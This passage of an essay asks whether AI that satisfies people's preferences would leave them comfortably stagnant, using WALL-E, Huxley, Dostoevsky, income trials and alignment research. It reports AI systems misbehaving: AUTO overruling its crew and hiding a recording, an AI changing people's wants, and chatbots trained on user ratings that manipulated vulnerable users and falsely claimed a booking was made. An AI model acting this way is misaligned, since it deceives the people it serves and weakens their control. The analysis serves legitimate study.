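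Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People may keep getting richer, through investments or a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions and most activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to people. In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. On this argument, comfort without influence may not last. The Axiom's passengers have given the machines nothing in return for seven hundred years, yet the machines still serve them well. Stanton doesn't have to explain why they do, but in the real world the question matters a great deal.

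The argument is a chain of plausible steps, not a measurement of anything that has happened. A sceptic can point out that labour kept its share of income through a century of mechanisation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complicated ones, but AI may be able to do those too. Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison because their governments don't need to tax their citizens much. Many of these governments have been unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people build while they have leverage may therefore survive its loss, though the comparison is limited because even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials.

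*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a transfer of authority to AI, then an erosion of human agency, then the loss of any realistic way back, and argues that evidence for one step does not establish the next. Kulveit and colleagues make the transfer of authority easy to believe, but the argument is weakest on the last step. It needs to explain more fully why people could never reverse the transfer, given that they would have noticed it and would still outnumber the owners of the machines.

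Much of this reasoning would not apply to a single superintelligence that aimed to satisfy human preferences, because it would go on serving people who had no leverage over it. But Kulveit and colleagues say that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough. A thousand obedient systems, each working for a different company, could still produce an economy that nobody had chosen.

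### AUTO compared with a superintelligence

AUTO's order is a good model of a badly specified aim. The chief executive wanted people to survive, and in 2110 that meant staying away from Earth. He passed on the instruction but left out the condition that made it sensible. AUTO knows the order's purpose, since it tells the captain that he will survive aboard the Axiom, but it does not reconsider the order when it sees a living plant. A cleverer AUTO with the same order would only have been harder to stop. For instance, it would not have played the captain the secret recording when he demanded an explanation.

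Adding the words "unless the Earth recovers" to the order would have been enough here, and the company's original plan did contain that condition. But nobody can list in advance everything that might change in seven hundred years, so the people living under an order have to be able to revise it. The chief executive took that power away when he told the autopilots to take control of everything.

AUTO is also a poor model of the AI that people cite the film to warn against, because it overrules the living to obey one dead man instead of giving them what they want. A preference-satisfying superintelligence would turn the ship round as soon as the captain and his passengers asked. But nobody was asking before the seedling arrived. An AI that looked only to present preferences might have given up the yearly probes as well, since no one aboard was waiting for news from Earth. The passengers would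 then have stayed in space indefinitely, without a secret order or a villain keeping them there.

The captain also wins too easily. He lures AUTO downstairs with a projected picture of the plant, stands on legs he has never used, and turns AUTO off with a switch on its body. Meanwhile, a crowd of defective robots fights the ship's guards for him, and WALL-E lets the detector crush him to keep it open. A superintelligence would probably anticipate tricks like these. If it did not want humans to regain control, there is little reason to expect that they could.

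*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a simple off switch may not be enough, and lists human dependence among the problems. The captain can safely switch AUTO off because other machines keep the air on and fly the ship home. If a single superintelligence ran everything that kept people alive, switching it off would cut off their life support, as happened to Vashti when the Machine stopped.

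## Whether satisfied people stop striving

In *WALL-E*, the Axiom's passengers seem to live in comfort for seven hundred years without destroying any of it out of boredom. The narrator of Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864), a spiteful retired civil servant in St Petersburg known as the Underground Man, predicts that people who had every comfort would wreck it on purpose. If he is right, the claim that satisfaction causes stagnation is false, because satisfied people would revolt.

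### The Underground Man's prediction

The Underground Man is arguing with Russian reformers of his day, chiefly Nikolai Chernyshevsky, who held that people behave badly only because they misunderstand their own interests. Once science had worked those interests out, they believed, everybody would act sensibly and live in a crystal palace. The Underground Man replies that the reformers have overlooked people's interest in choosing for themselves, even when they choose something harmful. He says that a man given so much prosperity that he need only sleep, eat cakes and continue the species will risk the cakes to prove that he is not a piano key played by the laws of nature. He predicts that some gentleman with a mocking face will propose kicking over the whole arrangement and will find followers.

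In Huxley's opposite scene, the Savage throws the Deltas' soma out of a window and tells them they are free, and they attack him. Neither scene is evidence of how real people would behave, and the Underground Man is unreliable even about his own opinions, since he swears that he doesn't believe a word he has written and then half takes it back. His prediction also falls short of what an opponent of the Last Man would want. People who smash their comforts out of spite have not developed, and their provider could satisfy the spite by giving them more things to smash.

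The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* also makes a milder suggestion, which is easier to test, that people may be like chess players, who enjoy the game more than the end of it. If so, they would not want everything handed to them, and they would look for something to do if it were.

### How much happiness people would choose

Many philosophical and economic theories assume that people without practical limits would take as much of any good thing as they could get. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, tested this by asking two samples, of 2,392 and 6,239 people, to choose their ideal level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, longevity and intelligence. Many stopped well short of the maximum. Briefly's *How Much Happiness Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, a popular summary of the research, puts the usual answer at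 70 to 80 per cent. Hornsey told Medical Xpress (2018) that people's notions of perfection "embrace both light and dark". People in "holistic" cultures, which emphasise contradiction, change and context, chose less of all seven than people elsewhere.

Some participants may just dislike ticking the end of a scale, but that can't easily explain the difference between cultures, because people in holistic cultures gave answers as high as everyone else's when asked about the ideal society.

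The answers about happiness fit the Underground Man's view, since people who would turn down complete bliss are not longing to become last human beings. But the participants were just as moderate about intelligence and about freedom, which he thinks people prize above everything. Moderate ideals are also easier to reach. A woman who wants three-quarters of the intelligence she could have might happily stop there, whereas someone who always wanted more would have a reason to go on. The participants were also describing a life they had never had, so they may not actually choose what they said they would.

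### Boredom and electric shocks

*Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) reports 11 studies in which people sat alone for 6 to 15 minutes, without phones, books or pens, and were asked to entertain themselves with their thoughts. In the best-known study, students first received a mild electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. They then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that would shock them again. Of the 42 who had said they would pay, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed it at least once. One of those men pressed it 190 times, and the researchers left him out of their averages.

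Wilson and colleagues concluded that most people would rather do something than nothing, even if it is unpleasant. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, disagreed with that reading of the data. Most of the 42 people who could press a button to shock themselves never did, and on average the participants had found thinking "somewhat enjoyable". Of the 18 who shocked themselves, 14 said they were curious about the shock, and only four mentioned boredom. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and that the data had surprised them.

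Later experiments favour curiosity as the explanation. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, repeated the procedure in four experiments with 254 people. In one, participants could choose the strength of the shock, and 62 of 70 shocked themselves. People who only wanted a distraction from their thoughts should have stuck to the mildest shock, but many also took strong ones. Participants kept shocking themselves even when the researchers helped them to think of pleasant things.

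On either reading, people with nothing to do soon start doing something, which makes it harder to believe in last human beings who are never restless. But the activity need not be demanding. In another of Wilson's studies, 15 people who could read, listen to music or browse the web rated their enjoyment at 6.9 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.2 for 15 who could only think. Vashti is hardly ever without a lecture, and the Axiom's passengers float along with screens in front of their faces. The experiments explain why they would want the lectures and the screens, but don't show whether they would ever want more.

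### The value of effort

*The Effort Paradox* (2018), by Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola, reviews research on effort. People and animals usually avoid effort when they can get the same reward without it. Yet effort can add to the value of what it produces, and sometimes, as in mountaineering, it is much of the appeal. A well-known example is the "IKEA effect", which Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely described in 2012. People who had folded their own paper figures valued these amateurish objects about as highly as figures folded by experts. The effect disappeared when participants failed to finish or had to take their work apart.

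If people value things partly because they worked for them, a provider that delivers everything finished takes away something they would miss. That is close to Reginster's account of what the last human beings have lost. But the experimenters in such studies usually assign the task. People may be glad afterwards that they made an effort and still take the easy option when someone offers it, just as a man can be glad after every run and still stay in bed most mornings. The offer of help comes before the effort, when he has yet to feel that satisfaction. So the research shows that people can value effort, but not that they would choose it.

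### Less work, less effort, less development

The stories tend to treat doing less paid work, making less effort and developing less as a single change, but these can happen separately. Suppose a bus driver inherits enough to live on. If he resigns and takes up the cello, he does no paid work but may be trying harder and improving faster than he has for years. If he keeps driving the same route, his paid work and effort continue, but he may have stopped developing as a driver after his second year. If he resigns and watches television, all three decline.

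The passengers in *WALL-E* have lost all three. Nietzsche's last human beings still work, though without strain. Comfortable stagnation concerns only development, which is the hardest of the three to measure. Most research on people who receive money measures paid work, but a fall in working hours could mean either that people are stagnating or that they are using the time to develop, for example by learning the cello.

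### When money worries ease

When a distant relative left Dostoevsky's Underground Man six thousand roubles, he resigned from the civil service at once and settled down in his corner, where he neither rebels nor improves. Studies have mostly found that real lottery winners respond less sharply, working somewhat less. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that about half of the reduction in one American study, and 40 per cent of it in a Swedish one, came from people leaving work altogether. They warn that lottery players tend to be richer than the people a public income programme would serve, and perhaps fonder of risk.

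Their own trial avoids that problem by assigning the money at random. In Texas and Illinois, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and 2,000 others received $50 a month for comparison. Participants were between 21 and 40, and their average household income in 2019 was about $29,900, so the $1,000 payments raised household income by roughly 40 per cent. The researchers used surveys, government earnings records and time diaries that participants filled in on a phone.

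Compared with the comparison group, recipients worked one to two hours a week less, a fall of about 5 per cent, and their own earnings fell by about $1,800 a year. The share of people working or looking for work dropped by 3.9 percentage points, according to Vivalt and colleagues' September 2025 revision, or 4.1 points in another version of the abstract. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Still, the great majority of recipients carried on much as before. Smaller payments may do even less. Vivalt and colleagues mention a trial that gave 400 mothers of newborn babies $333 a month, and its evaluators found no effect on the mothers' employment.

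The time diaries come closest to measuring effort. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small changes in the time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. The money didn't lead people to spend more time bettering themselves, as some had hoped, but the result gives little support to the idea of the Last Man either, because recipients didn't give up self-improvement. The leisure category also includes both dozing in front of the television and building a model ship, and people in tiring jobs may have needed the rest.

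The evidence on development is mixed. Recipients became more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but the number who started one did not rise significantly. The money had no significant effect on degrees either. CBPP, a Washington think tank that favours stronger income support, argues in *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* that the effects differed by age. Recipients in their twenties worked a little under two hours a week less but spent most of that time on education, while the trial detected no effect on employment among those aged 30 to 40. Vivalt and colleagues are more cautious. In a comparison they had planned in advance, younger recipients did seem to complete more years of education, but the difference was not statistically significant, and older recipients completed, if anything, fewer. The money may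 well have helped some young people to develop, but the trial was not large enough to settle whether it did.

None of this tests the causal claim directly, because the recipients were not satisfied for long. Their reported well-being rose in the first year, then fell back to that of the comparison group, but the fall in paid work grew during the trial. It is hard to attribute that fall to satisfaction when people were working less even in years when they felt no better than the comparison group. They also knew that the payments would end. They searched more for work in the last year, and after the payments stopped, the gap in employment shrank until it was no longer significant.

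The trial counts against the idea that moderate comfort is enough to make people stop striving. It also suggests that satisfying someone completely would take much more than a bigger income, if wants keep growing as fast as the participants' seem to have done. A rich government could pay more, but the payment might never catch up with people's wants.

### Calhoun's mice

Those who expect comfort to ruin people often cite John Calhoun's mouse colonies, as Quillette did in an article about WALL-E's Axiom. In the late 1960s Calhoun, an ecologist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice into a walled pen called Universe 25, about 2.6 metres on each side. They had nesting boxes, no predators, and enough food and water for several thousand animals. The colony grew to 620 by day 315 and later reached 2,200. Then mothers began to wound or abandon their young, and some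 males withdrew from the others and did little but eat, sleep and groom themselves. Births stopped. According to the magazine Distillations, no mice were left by the spring of 1973. *Death Squared* (Calhoun, 1973) made the colony famous, and Calhoun encouraged people to see it as a picture of their own future.

Calhoun's animals were not satisfied, however. *Escaping the Laboratory* (Ramsden and Adams, 2009), a history of the experiments and their influence, notes that the rats in his earlier colonies had everything they needed "except space". Animals kept meeting others they would rather have avoided, and *The urban animal* (Ramsden, 2009) explains that they could not flee the sealed enclosure, so stress and violence spread. If anything, this is what happens when a provider meets every want except a very important one.

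Research on crowded people did not support the gloomy comparison with Calhoun's rodents. The psychologist Jonathan Freedman had people carry out tasks at different densities and found few ill effects. Feeling crowded seems to depend heavily on how much privacy and control a person has. Calhoun later tried to design colonies that could cope with higher densities.

It is also doubtful that the mice would behave the same way again. Calhoun ran Universe 25 once, and its founders came from an inbred laboratory strain, so disease or harmful mutations might explain the sterility as well as social breakdown does. In a 1966 thesis, Kessler started with four strains and packed his mice even more tightly. Many infants died, but the adults stayed generally healthy, and the populations levelled off instead of collapsing. Gwizdałła and Duś tried to simulate Calhoun's colony in *The Calhoun Experiment Study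 by Means of Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), but had to guess many figures he had not reported. Only a few dozen of their thousands of runs matched his numbers for the period of growth, and in some the colony died out early. They suspect that his result was "a very particular run".

Calhoun recorded births, deaths, fighting and the care of young, so even a reliable version of his experiment would not have shown whether a satisfied animal stops learning. His colony also died out in five years, whereas the Axiom's passengers in WALL-E have stagnated comfortably for seven centuries and still have babies.

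### People nobody has studied

The adults in the American trial had grown up among people who had to earn a living. Vashti and the Axiom's passengers, like their parents and grandparents, were born into a world that provided everything they needed. No study follows anyone like them, because no such people exist. The children of very rich families come closest. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century most people might no longer have to worry about money, and he called the rich of his own day "our advance guard". He found them depressing, and thought that most people with a private income and no duties or ties had failed to make anything of their freedom. This was one man's impression of his acquaintances, and some of them might have disagreed. Heirs are also an imperfect comparison because they compete with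 one another and are usually expected to look after the fortune.

None of the studies involved a provider that could remove boredom as well as want. Boredom, curiosity and the wish for a challenge might lead comfortable people to strive, as the Underground Man's chess player suggests, but a sufficiently capable provider could address all three. If it kept people constantly amused, they might stagnate far more thoroughly than any lottery winner has. It could instead find each person a problem slightly beyond her ability, so that being satisfied included having something to strive for. The existing evidence doesn't show which people would prefer, because researchers have never been able to offer either for more than an hour or two.

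Today's chatbots are a long way from such a provider, though some people already use them every day for advice, company and encouragement. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore during the spring of 2025. The participants most often reported feeling more capable, though many feared becoming dependent, and one caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. The study recorded how people felt rather than what they could do, and the experiments on skill loss give some reason to doubt that people who feel more capable are more capable. The participants had also all learned to think, write and add up before they had chatbots to do these things for them.

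## What an AI that satisfies preferences would do

An AI that aims to satisfy a person's preferences might keep her amused for life, or it might find her problems worth working on. Which it does depends on whether it counts her present preferences, the ones she would have if she were better informed, or the ones she has after the AI has changed them.

### Ana and the violin

Ana half wants to learn the violin, and a very capable AI looks after her. It can (A) keep her comfortable, (B) help her through a hard year of practice, or (C) remove her wish for anything difficult. The table shows invented scores out of ten that Ana might give these lives.

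| Which preferences count | A: comfort | B: a year of practice | C: no wish for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| The preferences she ends up with | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Informed preferences | 5 | 9 | 1 |

Ana likes the idea of playing, but a year of scales sounds tiring to her and having her wishes altered sounds horrible. An AI that followed her present preferences would choose A.

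Ana's final preferences depend on what the AI does. Comfort leaves her tastes unchanged, so she still gives it a 7. After a year of practice, she loves the violin but can hear her own wrong notes, so she gives B an 8. After C, she wants nothing she doesn't have, so she gives it a 10. An AI that maximized her final score would choose C, the life she now likes least. It would also be comparing scores based on different preferences, since the 10 comes from an Ana whom the AI has altered and the 8 from an Ana who has learned to play.

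If Ana understood all three lives, she would know how much she would enjoy playing and what she would miss by choosing comfort. Her rating of B would rise to 9, and her rating of comfort would fall to 5. An AI that followed these informed preferences would choose B.

Now suppose Ana hears a friend play and becomes so eager to learn that B scores 8 by her present preferences, while comfort stays at 7. An AI that follows her present preferences will now help her practise. So this rule leads to stagnation only when people already prefer comfort to the things that would develop them, as Zarathustra's crowd does.

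Informed preferences don't always favour development either. Someone with an Epicurean outlook might know exactly what learning an instrument is like and still prefer comfort to practice.

Life A resembles the life of Nietzsche's last human beings, whose comforts match wants they already had. Life C resembles *Brave New World*, where the State gets rid of inconvenient wants. Forster's Machine and AUTO, the autopilot in *WALL-E*, do not optimise anyone's preferences, so they are warnings about other kinds of machine. None of the four works has a provider that would choose Life B, though the ship's computer in *WALL-E* comes close when it spends half the night answering the captain's questions about farming.

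### When the AI can change what people want

The AI can choose C only because it can change what Ana wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this ability mathematically. In the usual model of a planning AI, each action earns a score from a fixed scoring function, and the AI tries to maximize the total. Carroll and colleagues let the score also depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change.

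R(θ, a) is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to action a. At each step t, the AI takes an action aₜ while the person is in state θₜ. To add up the scores, the designer has to decide which state of mind to use. It could be the state at the start (θ₀), the state when each action is taken (θₜ) or the state at the end. If the best course of action depends on which state is used, the model has no single right answer, and the designer has to make a moral choice.

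Their simplest example is Bob, to whom an AI can show conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, its total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. If it goes by what Bob thinks at the end, it will convert him even if it plans only one step ahead.

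They compare eight rules for choosing whose scores count, and find a cost in each.

| Rule | Whose preferences score each step | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Often gives the AI a reason to make her easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Gives the AI an even freer hand to change her |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
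| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at that step without the AI | The AI cannot help her to better preferences than she would have reached alone |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but the AI must leave their natural development unchanged | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person's at that step, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and some manipulation pays at once |
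| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set that is |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, and none may rate the result below inaction | Inaction may be the only thing left |

In Ana's table, her present preferences correspond to the initial rule, and the preferences she ends up with correspond to the final rule. Informed preferences are one candidate for the privileged set.

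"What she wants now" can refer to either the initial rule or the real-time rule. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it for fast food. Under the initial rule the assistant refuses, and under the real-time rule it places the order. Ana's wish might likewise score 8 in January and 4 in February, when her fingers hurt. The real-time rule would let her stop, but the initial rule would keep her practising.

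Keeping her at it, as a good teacher might, can go badly wrong. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An AI that follows his initial wish encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one for ever, though he hates it. The initial rule can also lock in one person's beliefs. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer records his preferences, the AI will keep him one, pulling him back if he starts to change his mind.

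The real-time rule leads to something closer to Huxley. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about cases where an AI can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another. If the best long-run average score is higher after the switch than without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the switch, because the loss comes once and the gain comes every year. Suppose that removing Ana's wish for difficulty scores −20 in the first year, while she can still object, and 10 in every later year, while playing the violin scores 8 every year. Both totals reach 120 after fifteen years, and after that the total for removing the wish is higher. An AI that planned over the rest of her life would remove the wish despite her objections.

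Making the AI short-sighted does not reliably solve this. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but lowers the user's trust later. A recommender that looks only one step ahead keeps showing clickbait, while one that plans further ahead would stop. Planning ahead removes some reasons to manipulate people, though it also creates new ones.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight rules. It lets the AI depart from inaction only if the result would be at least as good by every set of preferences the person could come to have. An AI could apply this test before changing anyone, as it would need to if a crowd asked it to turn them into last human beings. But the test would also rule out most teaching. Suppose inaction leaves Ana in her present comfort. With the scores in the table, the AI may not help her practise, because she now prefers comfort. Even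 if she longed to play, the AI would have to leave her where she was, because it could create an Ana who had lost all wish for difficulty, and that Ana would presumably object to the practice. The rule that best protects people from having their wants tampered with can therefore leave them in comfortable stagnation if they are already there.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that a designer must either build an AI that does little but is unlikely to wrong anyone, or make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of how to do it. Their model also has no direct way to express what a person thinks about being changed, which most helpers would consider. Ana might accept changes that come from practice and reject any that the AI makes behind her back, even if both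 left her equally pleased.

### Should the AI aim at preferences at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for an AI that assists people over long periods. People construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and a score leaves out the reasons. Ana may give practice a 5 because she is afraid of looking foolish, or because her baby needs her in the evenings. A friend would encourage her in the first case and drop the subject in the second.

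The scores also make sense only if Ana has made up her mind. Some values are so unlike each other that she may have no settled preference between a life with more music and a life with more time for her family. An AI that needs scores will assign them anyway, and may then steer her towards a life she has not yet decided she prefers.

Tan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution. Informed preferences work well when a person changes her mind because she has learned something, as the captain in *WALL-E* does. But people also change by drifting, by adapting to bad circumstances, or by taking up an art to learn to appreciate it, and their new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. A year of practice might create Ana's love of the violin instead of revealing it. If so, there may be no fact, before she starts, about what she would want if she were informed,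 and the 9 in the table is an assumed answer to the question the AI needs to settle.

Tan and colleagues also describe how an obedient assistant could come to manipulate its user. Suppose the assistant earns a score for how well it carries out each instruction and tries to maximise the total over months. It can raise the total by doing better work, or by persuading its user to ask for easier things. Tan and colleagues suggest building assistants that have no preference between one series of instructions and another, so that the assistants gain nothing by steering the user. They admit that nobody yet knows how to do this on a large scale.

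*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related objection that people form their preferences partly through using AI systems. Checking only whether a system satisfies their expressed preferences therefore cannot distinguish respect for their agency from success at shaping what they want. Ruan (2026) applies the point to markets in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. Economists often treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, but this evidence is weaker when the supplier helped create the want, as with the soma that Mond's citizens freely choose every evening.

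Tan and colleagues propose that, instead of satisfying preferences, a general-purpose AI should meet standards for a good assistant that society would have to agree on. They describe a good assistant as one that admits it is unsure what a person values and does not pretend to know which of two hard options is better. It gives her what she needs to decide for herself, lets her values grow, and avoids manipulating them. Such an assistant would never choose C. It would tell Ana truthfully what a year of practice is like, offer to help, and leave the decision to her.

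This fits most people's idea of decent help better than any of the eight rules. But Tan and colleagues say that an assistant should allow values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways, and it is hard to decide which ways those are. They rely on agreement among everyone affected. The citizens of the World State would readily agree that a good assistant hands out soma, because the State produced their opinions along with their wants. The proposal therefore works best for people whose values no powerful system has already shaped. And if the assistant always leaves the decision to Ana, she may decide to stay in her chair, so it might do little to prevent comfortable stagnation even though it would not cause it.

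### Humans who serve ants

Ana can at least imagine playing the violin, but a superintelligence might offer options that no human could understand. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, thinks most current ideas about how to direct a superintelligence would fail for this reason. Because he can't give examples of things humans can't conceive, he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by the servants.

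In the first memoir, the humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants. They do these tasks well but never develop science, so when a disease kills the ants in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do. Like an AI that serves present preferences, they help the ants with everything the ants know how to want. The ants suffer as a result because they cannot want medicine.

In the second case, the humans are free to use their own ideas, and they are motivated by the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony. They therefore farm anteaters and release them beside the ants to have more to kill. Some ants die as a result. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

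Three more memoirs describe safer humans. In one, the humans may study the world but not act on what they learn. In another, they may only inform the ants. In the third, they may take only actions that ants would recognise. A fungus destroys many colonies in all three. The ants' limited understanding restricts the help they get, just as Ana's present preferences restrict the help she gets when she scores comfort above practice.

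The sixth memoir comes closest to comfortable stagnation. Humans have spread to other planets to protect the ants, and are working to steer the Earth to safety as the sun ages. But they treat the Ant Hill as sacred and will not alter it, so the ants stay on Earth, living as they always have, and do not know what a planet is. Conitzer allows that some readers might find this acceptable, but wonders whether the ants would have liked to spread to other planets, even if it meant slightly different ant hills.

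In the seventh, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After much dispute, it decides that they would like to travel close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question means anything, because ants that could understand space travel would have to be different creatures. A similar problem arose with Huxley's Epsilons, whose informed selves would need far better minds. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

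The analogy is weakest where it relies on the ants being unable to learn. Ana can take a lesson, ask a violinist what playing is like, or try it for a month and stop, and people have come to understand many things that their ancestors could not. Conitzer grants that this would matter if nothing important were permanently beyond human understanding, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. Even if he is right, people can understand most of the choices that decide whether they go on developing, such as whether to study or raise a family. The analogy shows that informed preferences may fail at the limits of human understanding, but it doesn't show that an AI couldn't use them for a choice like whether Ana should take up the violin.

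### What approval already does to chatbots

Nobody has built an AI that can remove a wish, but developers do train chatbots partly on human approval. People rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them, so Carroll and colleagues compare the usual method of training on human ratings to the final rule.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when the ratings used to train a model come from its users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. In others,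 they asked for help with a booking, advice about trying something risky, or opinions on politics.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The therapy chatbot came to encourage violence and drug use. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, and users disliked being told so. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip by asking "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A user who decides to stay at home no longer wants a booking, so this was a small, unplanned version of the World State's method of satisfying people by reducing what they want.

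The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible, so that they rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 per cent were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and to encourage only them, giving everyone else proper advice. Adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

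The researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble and described the vulnerable users as gullible. They concede that the setting with advice about risky behaviour was unrealistic. The experiments therefore don't show how often commercial chatbots manipulate people, but they do show that a developer can produce manipulation without intending to, as long as some users reward it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real users. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, used software to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They considered a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality were false, her value judgements were not really her own, or her actions did not fit her values. Since a transcript seldom reveals someone's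 values, they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort a user's picture of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that a conspiracy was persecuting them. In others, it wrote users' messages to romantic partners in full, and the users appeared to send them.

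Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowering potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A developer who trained on these ratings alone would push a chatbot towards such conversations. The researchers suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to people's interests, but also that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If many people want someone else to decide for them, an AI that satisfied this present preference would leave them less practised at deciding.

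Some users who had sent messages Claude wrote regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Judging the AI by their later preferences would have caught the mistake. But most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. An AI that went by their final preferences would count these conversations as successes, as it would with the altered Ana.

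The study has limits. Claude models classified the conversations, though in a check more than 95 per cent of their ratings fell within one severity level of human labels. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Most of the figures concern what a conversation might lead to. Signs that users had actually come to hold distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Sharma and colleagues think these are underestimates, because people may regret something without going back to tell the chatbot. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers do not know why.

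These systems are very different from the AI in Ana's example. The model that Williams and colleagues trained was small even by 2024 standards, and its simulated conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Claude is much more capable, but it influences users through conversation, and they can close the window and ask a friend. It doesn't run their households or plan the next forty years of their lives. Developers also don't aim purely for users' approval. Tan and colleagues point out that the people companies pay to rate replies usually judge whether the replies are helpful, truthful and harmless, which is closer to setting standards for an assistant than to reporting their own wants.

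A superintelligence might be better or worse for Ana than today's chatbots. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. But a more capable AI would be better at working out what Ana would want if she understood her options, and at explaining those options to her. Greater ability would help it with B as much as with C, so more would depend on which of Ana's preferences its developers trained it to satisfy.

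## How far these stories can be trusted as arguments

Ana's scores are invented, and nobody would cite them as evidence about real violinists. Huxley and Stanton invented their characters too, yet writers on AI cite the World State's citizens and the Axiom's passengers almost as if they were real people. This is a mistake when arguing for the causal claim, but it matters less for the value claim, because people can judge an invented life as well as a real one, as long as they know which of its details they are reacting to.

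### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls the mistake "generalising from fictional evidence". He coined the phrase in a 2003 talk and wrote an essay about it in 2007, according to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*. When he tried to explain his subject, people kept asking whether he meant something like *The Terminator*.

Yudkowsky points out that writing a good story is a different task from forecasting. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30 per cent chance and another 10 per cent, or admit that she doesn't know, but Stanton had to either put his passengers in hover chairs or leave the chairs out. Each detail he added made the future easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly that way. People who have pictured a future vividly tend to argue from it as if it were a precedent, and Yudkowsky worries most that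 they then stop imagining anything else. Someone who starts from *WALL-E* will ask whether AI will put us in hover chairs, but may never ask whether it could find people problems worth working on.

Quillette makes roughly this mistake. It takes the film to imply that people would be disappointed if they got everything they wished for, then turns to Elon Musk's prediction that AI will do every job. But the Axiom's passengers show no disappointment before WALL-E arrives, and if they did, it would be because Stanton chose to write them that way.

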